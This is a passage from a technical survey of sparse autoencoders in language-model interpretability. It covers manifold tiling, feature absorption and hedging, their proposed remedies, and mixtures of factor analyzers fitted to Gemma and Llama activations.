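| Active latents per activation | 1-dimensional features | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
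|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

With 64 active latents, the SAE used about two atoms per dimension, as expected if each axis needs a positive and a negative atom. With 32, the shortage of active latents affected almost only the largest features. The SAE still used about two atoms per dimension for most features, but it used 647 atoms for the average 16-dimensional feature, and the explained variance within the 16-dimensional subspaces fell from 93% to 47%.

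It is less clear that such a shortage explains tiling in language models. An SAE with 64 active latents has far more than it needs to represent a ring, though many features share them. Dalili and Mahdavi extend their theorem to activations with several features and some noise, but $k$ is then the total number of active latents across all features. With 64 active latents, the extended theorem applies only to features with more than 64 dimensions, so it does not show that an SAE must tile the weekdays.

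### Why an L1 penalty favours extra atoms

An L1 penalty can reward tiling even when there is no shortage of latents. Dalili and Mahdavi study the L1 objective with the squared error halved, using the best possible code for every point and allowing negative strengths. They assume that the feature's activations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in $q\ge2$ dimensions and that the penalty weight $\lambda$ is below $t/\sqrt q$. The starting dictionary is a basis of $q$ perpendicular atoms, which could reconstruct every point exactly.

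The penalty stops it from doing so. It shrinks every strength by $\lambda$, and where no strength reaches zero, this leaves an error of

$$r=\lambda\,(\pm1,\pm1,\dots,\pm1),$$

with the same signs as the point's coordinates. Now add an atom of length 1 with coordinates $c$. Using it lowers the loss if its dot product with $r$ exceeds $\lambda$. For points whose signs match those of $c$, the dot product is $\lambda\|c\|_1$, which is greater than $\lambda$ unless the new atom lies along one of the axes. Every other direction in the subspace therefore improves the dictionary. The average loss falls by at least

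$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\big(\|c\|_1-1\big)^2 P,$$

where $P$ is the share of points with matching signs and no strength shrunk to zero.

On the ring, with $\lambda=0.1$, the two basis atoms code the point at 45 degrees, $(0.71,\,0.71)$, with a strength of 0.61 each, for a loss of 0.131. An extra atom in that direction codes the point with a strength of 0.9, for a loss of 0.095. This reduces the loss by 0.036, more than a quarter. The formula guarantees a reduction of only 0.0009 for such a point, because the proof leaves the old strengths unchanged and adds only a little of the new atom. The merged atom in the French recipe example arose in the same way, except that on a ring every direction between two atoms is a candidate for a new atom.

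If the SAE learns a basis and has spare latents that duplicate the basis atoms, turning one of the duplicates slightly towards the middle of the others lowers the loss. Dalili and Mahdavi conclude that such a dictionary is not even a local optimum, and they use both theorems to motivate an SAE whose units are whole subspaces.

This second result applies to L1 penalties and optimal codes. TopK does not penalize activation strength, so once three atoms reconstruct the ring exactly, a fourth adds no benefit on the ring. A TopK SAE might still gain from tiling, because using one latent for the weekday instead of two frees one of the k active latents for another feature. Dalili and Mahdavi make no claim about which solution TopK training reaches.

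### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on the manifold, and the number of latents in the group is no more than the dimension of the manifold's subspace. In shattering, each latent covers its own region, and distant points share almost no active latents. In dilution, several latents are active at each point and these sets overlap from point to point, but no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

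Capture is provably possible under strong conditions. The dictionary must contain a basis for the manifold's subspace, and no two atoms in the whole dictionary may be too similar. For a ring, the limit on absolute cosine similarity is 1/3. The theorem does not show that training leads to capture, because a few near-duplicate atoms violate the similarity condition and the proof replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealized search for the code.

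To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 manifolds, six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled them to the same average size. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds, with almost no noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on this data, with between 3 and 25 latents active per input.

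SAEs with few active latents shattered manifolds across atoms that also served other manifolds, while SAEs with many active latents moved into dilution. Bhalla and colleagues found the best capture in between, near four active latents. That is surprisingly low, since the 48 manifolds need 2.6 dimensions each on average and four of them together need about ten. A separate analysis of which latents were active together found the clearest groups at 8 to 16 active latents, which is more consistent with that estimate.

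Quantization theory and the first theorem of Dalili and Mahdavi explain what happens when too few latents are active, but not dilution, which appeared when more than enough were active. A likely cause of dilution is that TopK does not penalize using all k active latents, so redundant latents activate too.

For the test on a language model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. There were five types:

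- ReLU with an L1 penalty
- JumpReLU
- TopK
- BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number per token
- Matryoshka, with nested dictionaries.

Except for the L1 type, these had about 64, 128 or 256 active latents. The concepts included colours, temperatures, ages, years, places, weekdays, formality and sentence length. For most concepts, the researchers filled a template such as "They are … years old" with different values and recorded the activation at the last token. Whether the resulting curves are real structure in the model is a separate question.

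For each concept, they picked latents one by one, each time taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. They then switched off all the other latents and measured how much variance the chosen group explained. Under capture, explained variance would level off once the group had as many latents as the concept has dimensions. Averaged over concepts and SAE types, it levelled off only well beyond that point, so they conclude that these SAEs are in the dilution regime.

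Part of the excess has simpler explanations. Because strengths cannot be negative, an SAE needs at least $q+1$ atoms to reach every direction in a $q$-dimensional subspace, and in the experiment with known features it used about $2q$. Using $2q$ atoms is therefore compatible with an orderly basis. The prompts can also vary in more than one respect. The weekday prompts named a time as well as a day, so some of the atoms may represent the time. Neither explanation is likely to account for a plateau far above the dimension across all the concepts, but both make the SAE look further from capture than it is.

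Individual latents do look local. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a less technical account of the same research, shows one latent for cold weather at one end of the temperature curve and another for extreme heat at the other. But to represent years, most SAEs learned some latents that respond to the last digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. Ten digit latents and twenty decade latents could distinguish every year in two centuries, while tiling with one latent per year would take 200.

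The pattern is similar for months in another model, Mistral-7B. Dalili and Mahdavi examined a published SAE with 65,536 latents and found 77 that were active on at least a fifth of the occurrences of some month name and rarely on other text. Twelve of them dominated the ring on which the months lie, but they supplied only 28% of the total activation of the 77. Under simple tiling, with one latent per month, the twelve would have supplied nearly all of it.

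On Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs with up to 256 active latents and 65,536 in total have not captured curved concepts, even though adding active latents would be the obvious remedy if a shortage were the cause.

### How one manifold could take most of the dictionary

Tiling also uses up latents that could have gone to other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, adapted a model by Ari Brill of how neural networks divide their capacity. They assume that every latent serves a single feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The loss then splits into one term per feature, and training amounts to choosing how many latents $n_i$ each feature gets:

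$$\min_{n_1,n_2,\dots}\ \sum_i p_i\,L(n_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i=N .$$

Here $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is present and $L(n)$ is the average loss on a feature that has $n$ latents.

If every feature is simply present or absent, one latent is enough for each and a second is useless. The best SAE then has one latent for each of the $N$ most common features. Manifolds change this, because a second, tenth or thousandth latent may still lower the loss a little. Michaud and colleagues assume two power laws,

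$$p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)},\qquad L(n)\propto n^{-\beta}.$$

A large $\alpha$ means that features quickly become rare further down the list. A small $\beta$ means that the loss on a manifold keeps falling slowly for a long time.

At the best allocation, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes. Its value on feature $i$ is proportional to $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, and setting these values equal gives

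$$n_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)} .$$

The exponent decides whether the common features take over:

| | $\alpha<\beta$ | $\beta<\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of latents on the most common feature | shrinks towards zero | approaches a fixed share |
| Features with at least one latent | proportional to $N$ | proportional to $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |
| Total loss | proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$ | proportional to $N^{-\beta}$ |

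For example, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, a dictionary ten times as large covers only 5.4 times as many features. The loss falls along a smooth power law in both cases, so a smooth loss curve does not rule out the harmful case.

A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation with $\alpha=0.5$, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold with $\beta$ much smaller than $\alpha$, and made every other feature simply present or absent. An SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, because the other roughly 97 million latents all went to the manifold.

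That figure assumes practically unlimited data. In the simulation, feature number 3 million is about one five-billionth as common as the first. Even if the first were present on every token, feature number 3 million would appear about eight times in the 40 billion tokens of Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 run, and feature number 100 million would most likely not appear at all. An SAE of that size would have missed most of the crowded-out features anyway for lack of examples. The threshold between the regimes is the more useful result because it also matters for smaller dictionaries.

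The strongest objection comes from Michaud and colleagues themselves. When they trained SAEs on hollow spheres, where all points have the same length, the loss on the higher-dimensional spheres kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. When the lengths varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension, apparently because the SAEs had learned a positive and a negative atom for each axis. Features in real models often vary in strength, so the case with varying lengths may be more realistic.

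This seems to conflict with the theorem on L1 penalties, which favours extra atoms at every sufficiently large length. The encoder probably explains the difference, because a ReLU latent has a flat boundary. If a latent is active only within 15 degrees of its direction at length 1, it is active within 61 degrees at length 2 and never at length 0.5. Narrow tiles are therefore impossible when lengths vary, even though the best possible codes would use them. TopK instead compares latents with one another, and without biases it selects the same latents at every length. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU, so their reassuring result may not extend to TopK SAEs.

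### The unknown exponents

Michaud and colleagues leave open which regime real SAEs are in, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model, or whether the frequencies and losses follow power laws.

To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they are active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the frequencies fell with a slope of −0.74 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with about 32,000. They read this as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but their formula makes the slope $-(1+\alpha)$, which would give an $\alpha$ of −0.26 and −0.43. Negative values would put the SAEs safely in the harmless regime, but they can't hold for the whole list, because the number of features present in an average activation would then grow without limit. Latent frequencies are also an unreliable guide to $\alpha$,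 because splitting, absorption and tiling all change them. A second estimate, which Michaud and colleagues call highly speculative, is based on the exponents that describe how language models improve with size, and gives 0.07 or 0.34.

They measured $\beta$ at about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, which is probably too low. Their loss includes the sparsity penalty, which never falls below its value for one active latent. This floor makes the loss curve look flatter than the part that is still falling, and only that part affects where the next latent should go. On the ring, that part falls as $N^{-2}$. If Zador's rate of $N^{-2/d}$ also holds for these spheres, $\beta$ would be about 0.25 to 0.4. The plausible ranges for the two exponents would then overlap, so their comparison could fall on either side of the threshold.

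Tiling on a massive scale should be visible in the dictionary, because atoms that finely tile a low-dimensional manifold lie close together. Michaud and colleagues looked at Gemma Scope SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and did not find that a large share of atoms had a very similar neighbour. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, which had about 262,000 latents, each of those neighbours was dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters, and they wonder whether the SAE had started to tile a manifold there before half the latents died. In an SAE with 7,680 latents on the image model Inception v1, a sizeable share of atoms did have a very similar neighbour, though these may just be duplicates.

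Dalili and Mahdavi looked for redundancy in groups of similar atoms instead. In the Mistral-7B SAE, the median group had 1.67 atoms for each dimension needed to explain 80% of its variance. Unrelated atoms would give about 1.3, so the redundancy is modest.

These checks make extreme tiling of simple curves unlikely in the SAEs examined, but they would miss coarser tiling. Eight atoms around a ring have a similarity of only 0.71 to their neighbours, and on a manifold with many dimensions even thousands of atoms can be far apart. Measuring $\beta$ directly would require SAEs of many sizes on the same layer, with the loss on one concept's activations, such as those for the weekdays, recorded separately. Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B come in two sizes, which is too few to fit an exponent.

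## General features that miss their specific cases

A latent can appear to cover a whole concept but miss part of it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope latent that was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The paper calls this absorption because the specific latent takes over the general latent's role in the specific case.

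When a latent only splits, its replacements together still cover the concept. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent stays in the dictionary and its strongest examples all fit its description. Someone who relied on such a latent to detect biased or deceptive text wouldn't know which cases it missed.

### Why the general latent goes silent

Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $p$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ is the direction for the word "short". The child $c$ is present only when the parent $p$ is, but $p$ also occurs without $c$, on all other words that start with S.

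As in the punctuation example, the L1 penalty favours a merged atom, because reconstructing "short" takes a total strength of 2 with the atoms $p$ and $c$ but only 1.41 with $(p+c)/\sqrt2$. The other S words still require $p$, so the general latent remains in the dictionary but does not activate on "short".

Training can get there gradually. Suppose the second atom contains a share $\delta$ of the parent, so that it points along $c+\delta p$. Then

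$$p+c=(1-\delta)\,p+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\;\frac{c+\delta p}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}},$$

and the total strength is $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This falls steadily from 2 at $\delta=0$ through 1.62 at $\delta=0.5$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$, so every small step towards absorption lowers the penalty. A ReLU encoder can produce these codes. With encoder weights $p-c$, the general latent has a strength of 1 on the other S words and 0 on "short". Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for atoms whose length may vary.

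They also trained SAEs with four latents on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the SAE merged the parent into the child's latent. This absorption was only partial if the parent's strength varied, because the merged latent fixes the ratio of parent to child and the parent's own latent has to make up the difference. With both features at full strength, the parent's latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1, and when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, that latent did not activate.

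Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. When the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the general latent still dropped to 0.67 on cases where both occurred. A BatchTopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but it also absorbed the parent, because merging the two features into one atom frees an active latent for another feature.

Longer training is unlikely to help because the merger lowers the loss. By Dorrell's theorem, the best L1 dictionary cannot contain both a "short" latent and a complete latent for S.

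### Measuring absorption with first letters

Measuring absorption requires knowing when a general latent should be active. Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known and Gemma-2-2B can name them. They gave the model prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the activation at the word whose first letter it had to name. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, for each letter on these activations, and found that no SAE latent matched the probes.

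The S latent had an F1 score of 0.81. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's similarity. But on "short" this latent was about five times as strong as the S latent usually is, so it supplied about as much of the S direction. Switching it off damaged the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. Removing the S direction from its atom before switching it off eliminated this effect, so the model was using the S component that the latent had absorbed.

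They turned this case into a general measure:

1. Find the latent for each letter, or several latents if the letter has split (into capital and lowercase L, for example).
2. Collect the words on which all of these latents are silent but the probe gives the right letter.
3. Estimate how much each remaining latent contributes to the model's answer.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent contributes far more than any other and its atom points at least slightly along the probe.

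The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe gets right. It is probably too low because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's role. It also fails in roughly the last third of Gemma-2-2B's layers, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. Two papers report rates for BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 with 40 active latents, which means the general latent lost about half of the words it should have covered. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports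 0.19 with 100 active latents.

### The opposite problem in small dictionaries

Wide dictionaries may absorb more, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that narrow ones have a different problem, called hedging. When an SAE has too few latents for two correlated features, it mixes some of the missing feature into the latent for the other.

In their simplest experiment, the SAE had one latent for two features. The parent was present in 25% of activations, and the child in a fifth of those. The covariance matrix of the two features is then

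$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0.1875&0.0375\\0.0375&0.0475\end{pmatrix},$$

and the direction with the most variance is about $(0.97,\,0.24)$. It contains a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. The trained latent had almost exactly this ratio, in both its encoder weights and its atom. A negative correlation makes the off-diagonal entries negative, and the latent accordingly learned a negative share of the second feature. When the features were independent, it learned only one of them.

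Factor analysis with one factor and equal noise on both axes returns the same direction as this calculation. Psychologists call fitting too few factors underextraction, and Fava and Velicer studied its effects in 1996. The explanation carries over well because in both models a unit that reconstructs two correlated features imperfectly can have a lower error than one that reconstructs a single feature perfectly. One difference is dictionary learning's sparsity penalty. In the experiments, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented the mixing when the child could also occur alone, because a mixed latent was then active more often than a pure one. It did not prevent mixing when the child always occurred with its parent, because the mixed latent was then active no more often.

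| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | pressure for sparsity | pressure for low reconstruction error |
| Latents | both features have one | one feature has none |
| Relation needed | one feature (nearly) implies the other | any correlation |
| Encoder and atom of the general latent | only the encoder changes | both change in the same way |
| Worse in | wide dictionaries | narrow dictionaries |

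Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. An old atom that had contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. In one test, they added a single latent, which responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to the HTML attribute that links to stylesheets.

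On Gemma-2-2B, the old atoms moved along the new ones more than along random directions at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents. The effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below. Random directions are a lenient comparison because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and both the new atoms and the changes in the old ones probably favour the high-variance directions. The effect's decline with width is therefore better evidence for hedging than its presence at every width.

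### Antecedents in sparse regression

Clustering has no real precedent for absorption. If K-means gives "short" its own cluster, the cluster for words starting with S loses it, but this is expected because K-means assigns each point to only one cluster. In hierarchical clustering, the larger cluster contains the smaller one by construction, so it can't miss the smaller cluster's points.

A closer precedent comes from regression, where researchers use an L1 penalty (the lasso) to select a few relevant variables from many. Coding one activation is the same kind of problem, with the atoms as the variables. In 2006, Zhao and Yu gave a condition for the lasso to select the right ones, the irrepresentable condition. Let $D_S$ contain the atoms that belong in the code, and approximate any other atom $d_j$ by them as well as possible. The weights of this approximation are

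$$a=(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}D_S^\top d_j .$$

If all the true strengths are positive, the sum of these weights must lie between −1 and 1 for every outside atom. When this condition holds with some margin, the lasso finds the right variables with probability approaching 1 as the data grow. When the condition clearly fails, no penalty makes the selection reliable.

For "short", the right atoms are $p$ and $c$. If the dictionary contains the merged atom as well as these two, its weights on $p$ and $c$ are both 0.71, and their sum of 1.41 breaks the condition. The L1 code then uses the merged atom and leaves out $p$. Any other atom strictly between $p$ and $c$ also breaks the condition.

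Zhao and Yu explain how a correct variable can go unused because another overlaps with it. But they take the variables as given, whereas an SAE also learns its atoms and can lower its loss by creating the atom that violates their condition. Once the dictionary consists of $p$ and the merged atom, the condition holds again, so checking it doesn't reveal the problem. The code for "short" is then the merged atom alone, and approximating $p$ by it takes a weight of only 0.71.

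Tree-structured sparse coding comes closer to a remedy. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2011) arranged the atoms in a tree and let an atom be active only if its parent was. They replaced the L1 penalty with

$$\Omega(z)=\sum_{g} w_g\,\|z_g\|,$$

where each group $g$ consists of one atom and all its descendants, and $w_g$ is a weight. When the penalty sets a whole group to zero, it switches off an atom together with everything below it. A specific atom can't stay on after the penalty has removed its parent's group.

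In the two-feature example, the groups are {parent, child} and {child}. With both weights at 1 and each group measured by its Euclidean length, coding "short" with $p$ and $c$ gives a penalty of $\sqrt{1+1}+1=2.41$. Putting the merged atom in the child's place gives $1.41+1.41=2.83$, because the child's strength of 1.41 counts in both groups. This reverses the preference, but not completely, because the child atom with the lowest penalty still contains about a third as much of $p$ as of $c$, which lowers the parent's strength to about 0.68. Jenatton and colleagues also considered a version that uses the largest entry of each group instead of its length. There, the separate atoms give a penalty of 2, and mixing any of $p$ into the child raises it.

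The method was originally used to learn hierarchies of image patches and document topics, with hundreds of atoms rather than thousands and a tree whose shape was fixed in advance. Nobody knows the right tree shape for a language model. Chanin and colleagues suggest the method as a possible cure for absorption, but there appears to be no published test of the original penalty on transformer activations.

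### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, need no tree. Bussmann and colleagues order the latents and require the first $m$ of them to reconstruct the activation by themselves, for several sizes $m$ at once:

$$\mathcal L(x)=\sum_{m}\|x-\hat x_m\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{aux}} .$$

Here $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the last term is the auxiliary loss against dead latents. Suppose the S latent belongs to the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent only to a larger one. On "short", the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 2 if the S latent is inactive and 1 if it is active with a strength of 1. The "short" latent can't reduce the smallest dictionary's error, because that dictionary doesn't contain it.

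The absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE with 65,536 latents in five nested dictionaries and an average of 40 active latents. Each letter needed an average of one latent instead of three. The nested SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. As the number of latents increased from 4,000 to 65,000, nested SAEs stayed level or improved on most measures, while other types often got worse.

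The effect also occurs in a smaller model trained on children's stories, for a concept other than spelling. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words that activated on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent did not activate on either name, and the names had latents of their own. A nested SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for both names and a general latent that still activated on both.

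The drawback of nested dictionaries is hedging, because the innermost one is a very narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption adds a negative component of the child feature to the general latent's encoder weights, while hedging adds a positive one. They therefore gave each nested dictionary its own weight in the loss. With one parent and three child features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made the two effects almost cancel out.

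On Gemma-2-2B, with 32,768 latents and ten runs per setting, the best compromise gave each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved several measures over equal weights and kept absorption low. But one set of weights can't balance every parent and child, because the right balance depends on how often they occur. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every run or at every level of sparsity.

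### Greedy encoders and explicit trees

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead of the loss. They used matching pursuit, a sparse coding algorithm that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993. It picks the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on what is left. With the atoms $p$ and $c$, the first step on "short" could subtract the contribution of $p$, and the second would then find $c$.

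On an artificial tree of 20 concepts, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parent concepts. A Matryoshka SAE avoided this but made the atoms of sibling concepts point away from each other more than the true directions did. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both parent-child and sibling relations unless the siblings were very similar. On four image models, it also reconstructed activations better than the other SAE types with the same number of active latents.

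The result was the reverse on a language model. Cao and colleagues trained the main designs on GPT-2 small with about 24,000 latents and found that matching pursuit absorbed more than an ordinary TopK SAE, though it reconstructed best. Sparse coding theory suggests why. In 2004, Tropp showed that a condition much like Zhao and Yu's also governs a close relative of matching pursuit. If the merged atom is in the dictionary, it matches "short" with a strength of 1.41, compared with 1 for $p$ or $c$, so the algorithm picks it first and leaves no residual. Merging also saves a step, which matters when the number of steps is limited. The greedy search can follow a good hierarchy once the dictionary has one, but it does little to preserve that hierarchy during training.

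The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues is the modern method most similar to Jenatton's. It requires a latent's parent to be active before the latent can be, and it uses a nested loss like that of Matryoshka SAEs. The tree doesn't have to be known in advance. During training, the method regularly moves latents that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens to parents that are often active or leave large errors.

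On GPT-2 small, it absorbed about as little as a Matryoshka SAE and reconstructed activations better. Its absorption was lower with about 6,000 latents and about equal with 49,000. But the strict rule left many more latents dead than other designs did. Absorption can also still occur under the rule, because a latent for "short" can sit under an unrelated parent, or under the S latent when the S latent is only faintly active. The usual measure would count only the first case.

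### Comparing latents across tokens

An L1 penalty adds up the cost of each token separately, so it can't reward a latent for covering a concept consistently. Jin and colleagues added a term that looks at a whole batch. For each latent $i$ it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar atom and adds

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2+\|Z_j\|_2\big),$$

where $Z_i$ lists the latent's strengths on all tokens in the batch and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two atoms, or zero if that is negative.

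With 90 other S words and 10 occurrences of "short", the L1 penalty totals 110 for separate atoms and 104 for the merged one, so it favours merging. The lengths in the new term sum to 13.2 for separate atoms and 14.0 for the merged one, so they favour separate atoms. This reversal requires the parent to occur alone more often than with the child. The sums are equal when the two counts are equal, and the merged atom has the lower sum when the parent occurs more often with the child. The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ favours separate atoms regardless of these counts, since it is 0 for them and 0.5 for the merged pair.

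This factor may account for most of the benefit. The comparison included OrtSAE, an earlier design that only penalizes similar atoms:

| Absorption rate, 100 active latents | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| BatchTopK with the cross-token term | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

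The Gemma figures are averages over five runs with 65,536 latents, and the confidence intervals for OrtSAE and the cross-token term overlap. The gap between them is wider on Llama, but that result comes from a single run. The Matryoshka SAE had the lowest rate on both models but slightly worse reconstruction. On a scale where 1 means the model's predictions are unchanged, it scored 0.960 on Gemma, compared with 0.963 for the cross-token term. Anyone who mainly wants reliable general latents would probably accept that difference.

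Nobody appears to have compared the remedies on models larger than these 8-billion-parameter ones or with dictionaries larger than about 65,000 latents. Qwen3-8B adds little to the comparison, because even the ordinary SAE showed almost no measurable absorption on it. All these rates come from the first-letter task, in which the parent is a spelling and the child is usually a single word. It is less certain that the remedies work as well for broader concepts, where nobody has a complete list of the cases a general latent should cover.

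## Mixtures of factor analyzers on language model activations

Splitting, tiling and absorption spread a concept over several latents, and an SAE doesn't record which latents belong together. A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) does record this, because each component groups a few directions of variation around its own centre. Shafran and colleagues believe they were the first to fit such mixtures to language model activations, and their largest mixtures are about as big as public SAEs. Their results are therefore the best available test of whether this older kind of model can do what SAEs do.

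### Fitting the mixtures

They trained 12 mixtures on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B, at layers 6 and 18, and Llama-3.1-8B, at layers 8 and 22. These layers are roughly one third and two thirds of the way through each model. At each layer they trained one mixture each with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components, using ten loadings per component. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations from the Pile, a large collection of text.

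Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, so a component needs 4,096 for its centre and 40,960 for its loadings. The largest mixture therefore needs

$$32{,}000\times(4{,}096+40{,}960)\approx1.44\text{ billion}$$

numbers. The noise variances and the components' shares of the data add only about 36,000. For comparison, an SAE with 131,072 latents on the same activations has about 1.07 billion weights.

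The small number of loadings also keeps the computation cheap. The estimated local coordinates of an activation in component $k$ are

$$\hat z_k=(I+W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}W_k)^{-1}W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}(x-\mu_k),$$

so the only matrix that is hard to invert has ten rows and ten columns. The formula pulls points slightly towards the centre. In the toy data, suppose the French component has its centre at $(2,0)$, a loading of $(0.8,\,0)$ and a noise variance of 0.1. The text at $(3,0)$ then gets a coordinate of 1.08 and comes back at $(2.86,\,0)$, a loss similar to the shrinkage under an L1 penalty.

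Ghahramani and Hinton fitted their mixtures by alternating between computing responsibilities and refitting the components. Shafran and colleagues used gradient descent on small batches instead, which suits a long stream of activations better. The two methods are closely related. If $\theta_k$ stands for the centre or the loadings of component $k$, and $C_k=W_kW_k^\top+\Psi$ is its covariance, then

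$$\frac{\partial\log p(x)}{\partial\theta_k}=R_k(x)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_k}\log\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_k,C_k).$$

Each activation thus affects a component's update in proportion to that component's responsibility for it. A component far from all activations has almost no responsibility for any of them and barely moves, much like a dead latent. The fit therefore depends on where the components are initialized.

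The main runs started from K-means centres, computed on a sample of 4 million activations, with random loadings. Shafran and colleagues compared this with two cheaper ways to place the centres:

| Starting centres | Steps to converge | Average distance between final centres | Standard deviation of these distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 28,008 | 108 | 65 |
| Randomly chosen activations | 26,136 | 144 | 106 |
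| Random noise | 38,880 | 72 | 10 |

Starting from K-means centres gave the best likelihood. Starting from random activations took slightly fewer steps and didn't require running K-means, but it reached a worse solution. Starting from random noise was slowest and often gave poor results. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart, so the small standard deviation in the last row may mean that many of the random-noise centres never moved far from where they started.

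### Why components do not collapse

Fitting a mixture by maximum likelihood can fail because the likelihood may have no maximum, a well-known problem of which Kiefer and Wolfowitz gave an example in 1956. Suppose each component has its own noise level $\sigma_k$ and one of them is centered exactly on a data point. Its density at that point is proportional to $\sigma_k^{-d}$ in $d$ dimensions, so it grows without limit as $\sigma_k$ shrinks, while the other components keep the density at the remaining points above zero. An optimizer can therefore keep raising the likelihood with a component that describes a single point. In 4,096 dimensions, making $\sigma_k$ ten times smaller adds about 9,400 to the log-density at that point. A component with ten loadings can do the same with 11 points at once, because a ten-dimensional flat surface can pass through any 11 points.

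In the MFA, all components share the noise term $\Psi$. A component's density is highest at its centre, where it equals

$$(2\pi)^{-d/2}\,|W_kW_k^\top+\Psi|^{-1/2}\ \le\ (2\pi)^{-d/2}\,|\Psi|^{-1/2}.$$

A component's loadings can shrink to zero, but the component can't become narrower than $\Psi$ allows. Shrinking $\Psi$ makes every component thinner. With equal noise variance $\psi$ in all coordinates, an activation at distance $r$ from the nearest component's flat surface loses $r^2/2\psi$ in log-density. As $\psi$ approaches zero, this loss grows much faster than the gain of $\tfrac d2\log(1/\psi)$.

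The argument fails if all the data lie exactly on the components' flat surfaces. The seven toy texts do if one component lies along each axis and a third sits at the recipe. But 32,000 ten-dimensional surfaces can pass through at most 352,000 points in general position, far fewer than 100 million.

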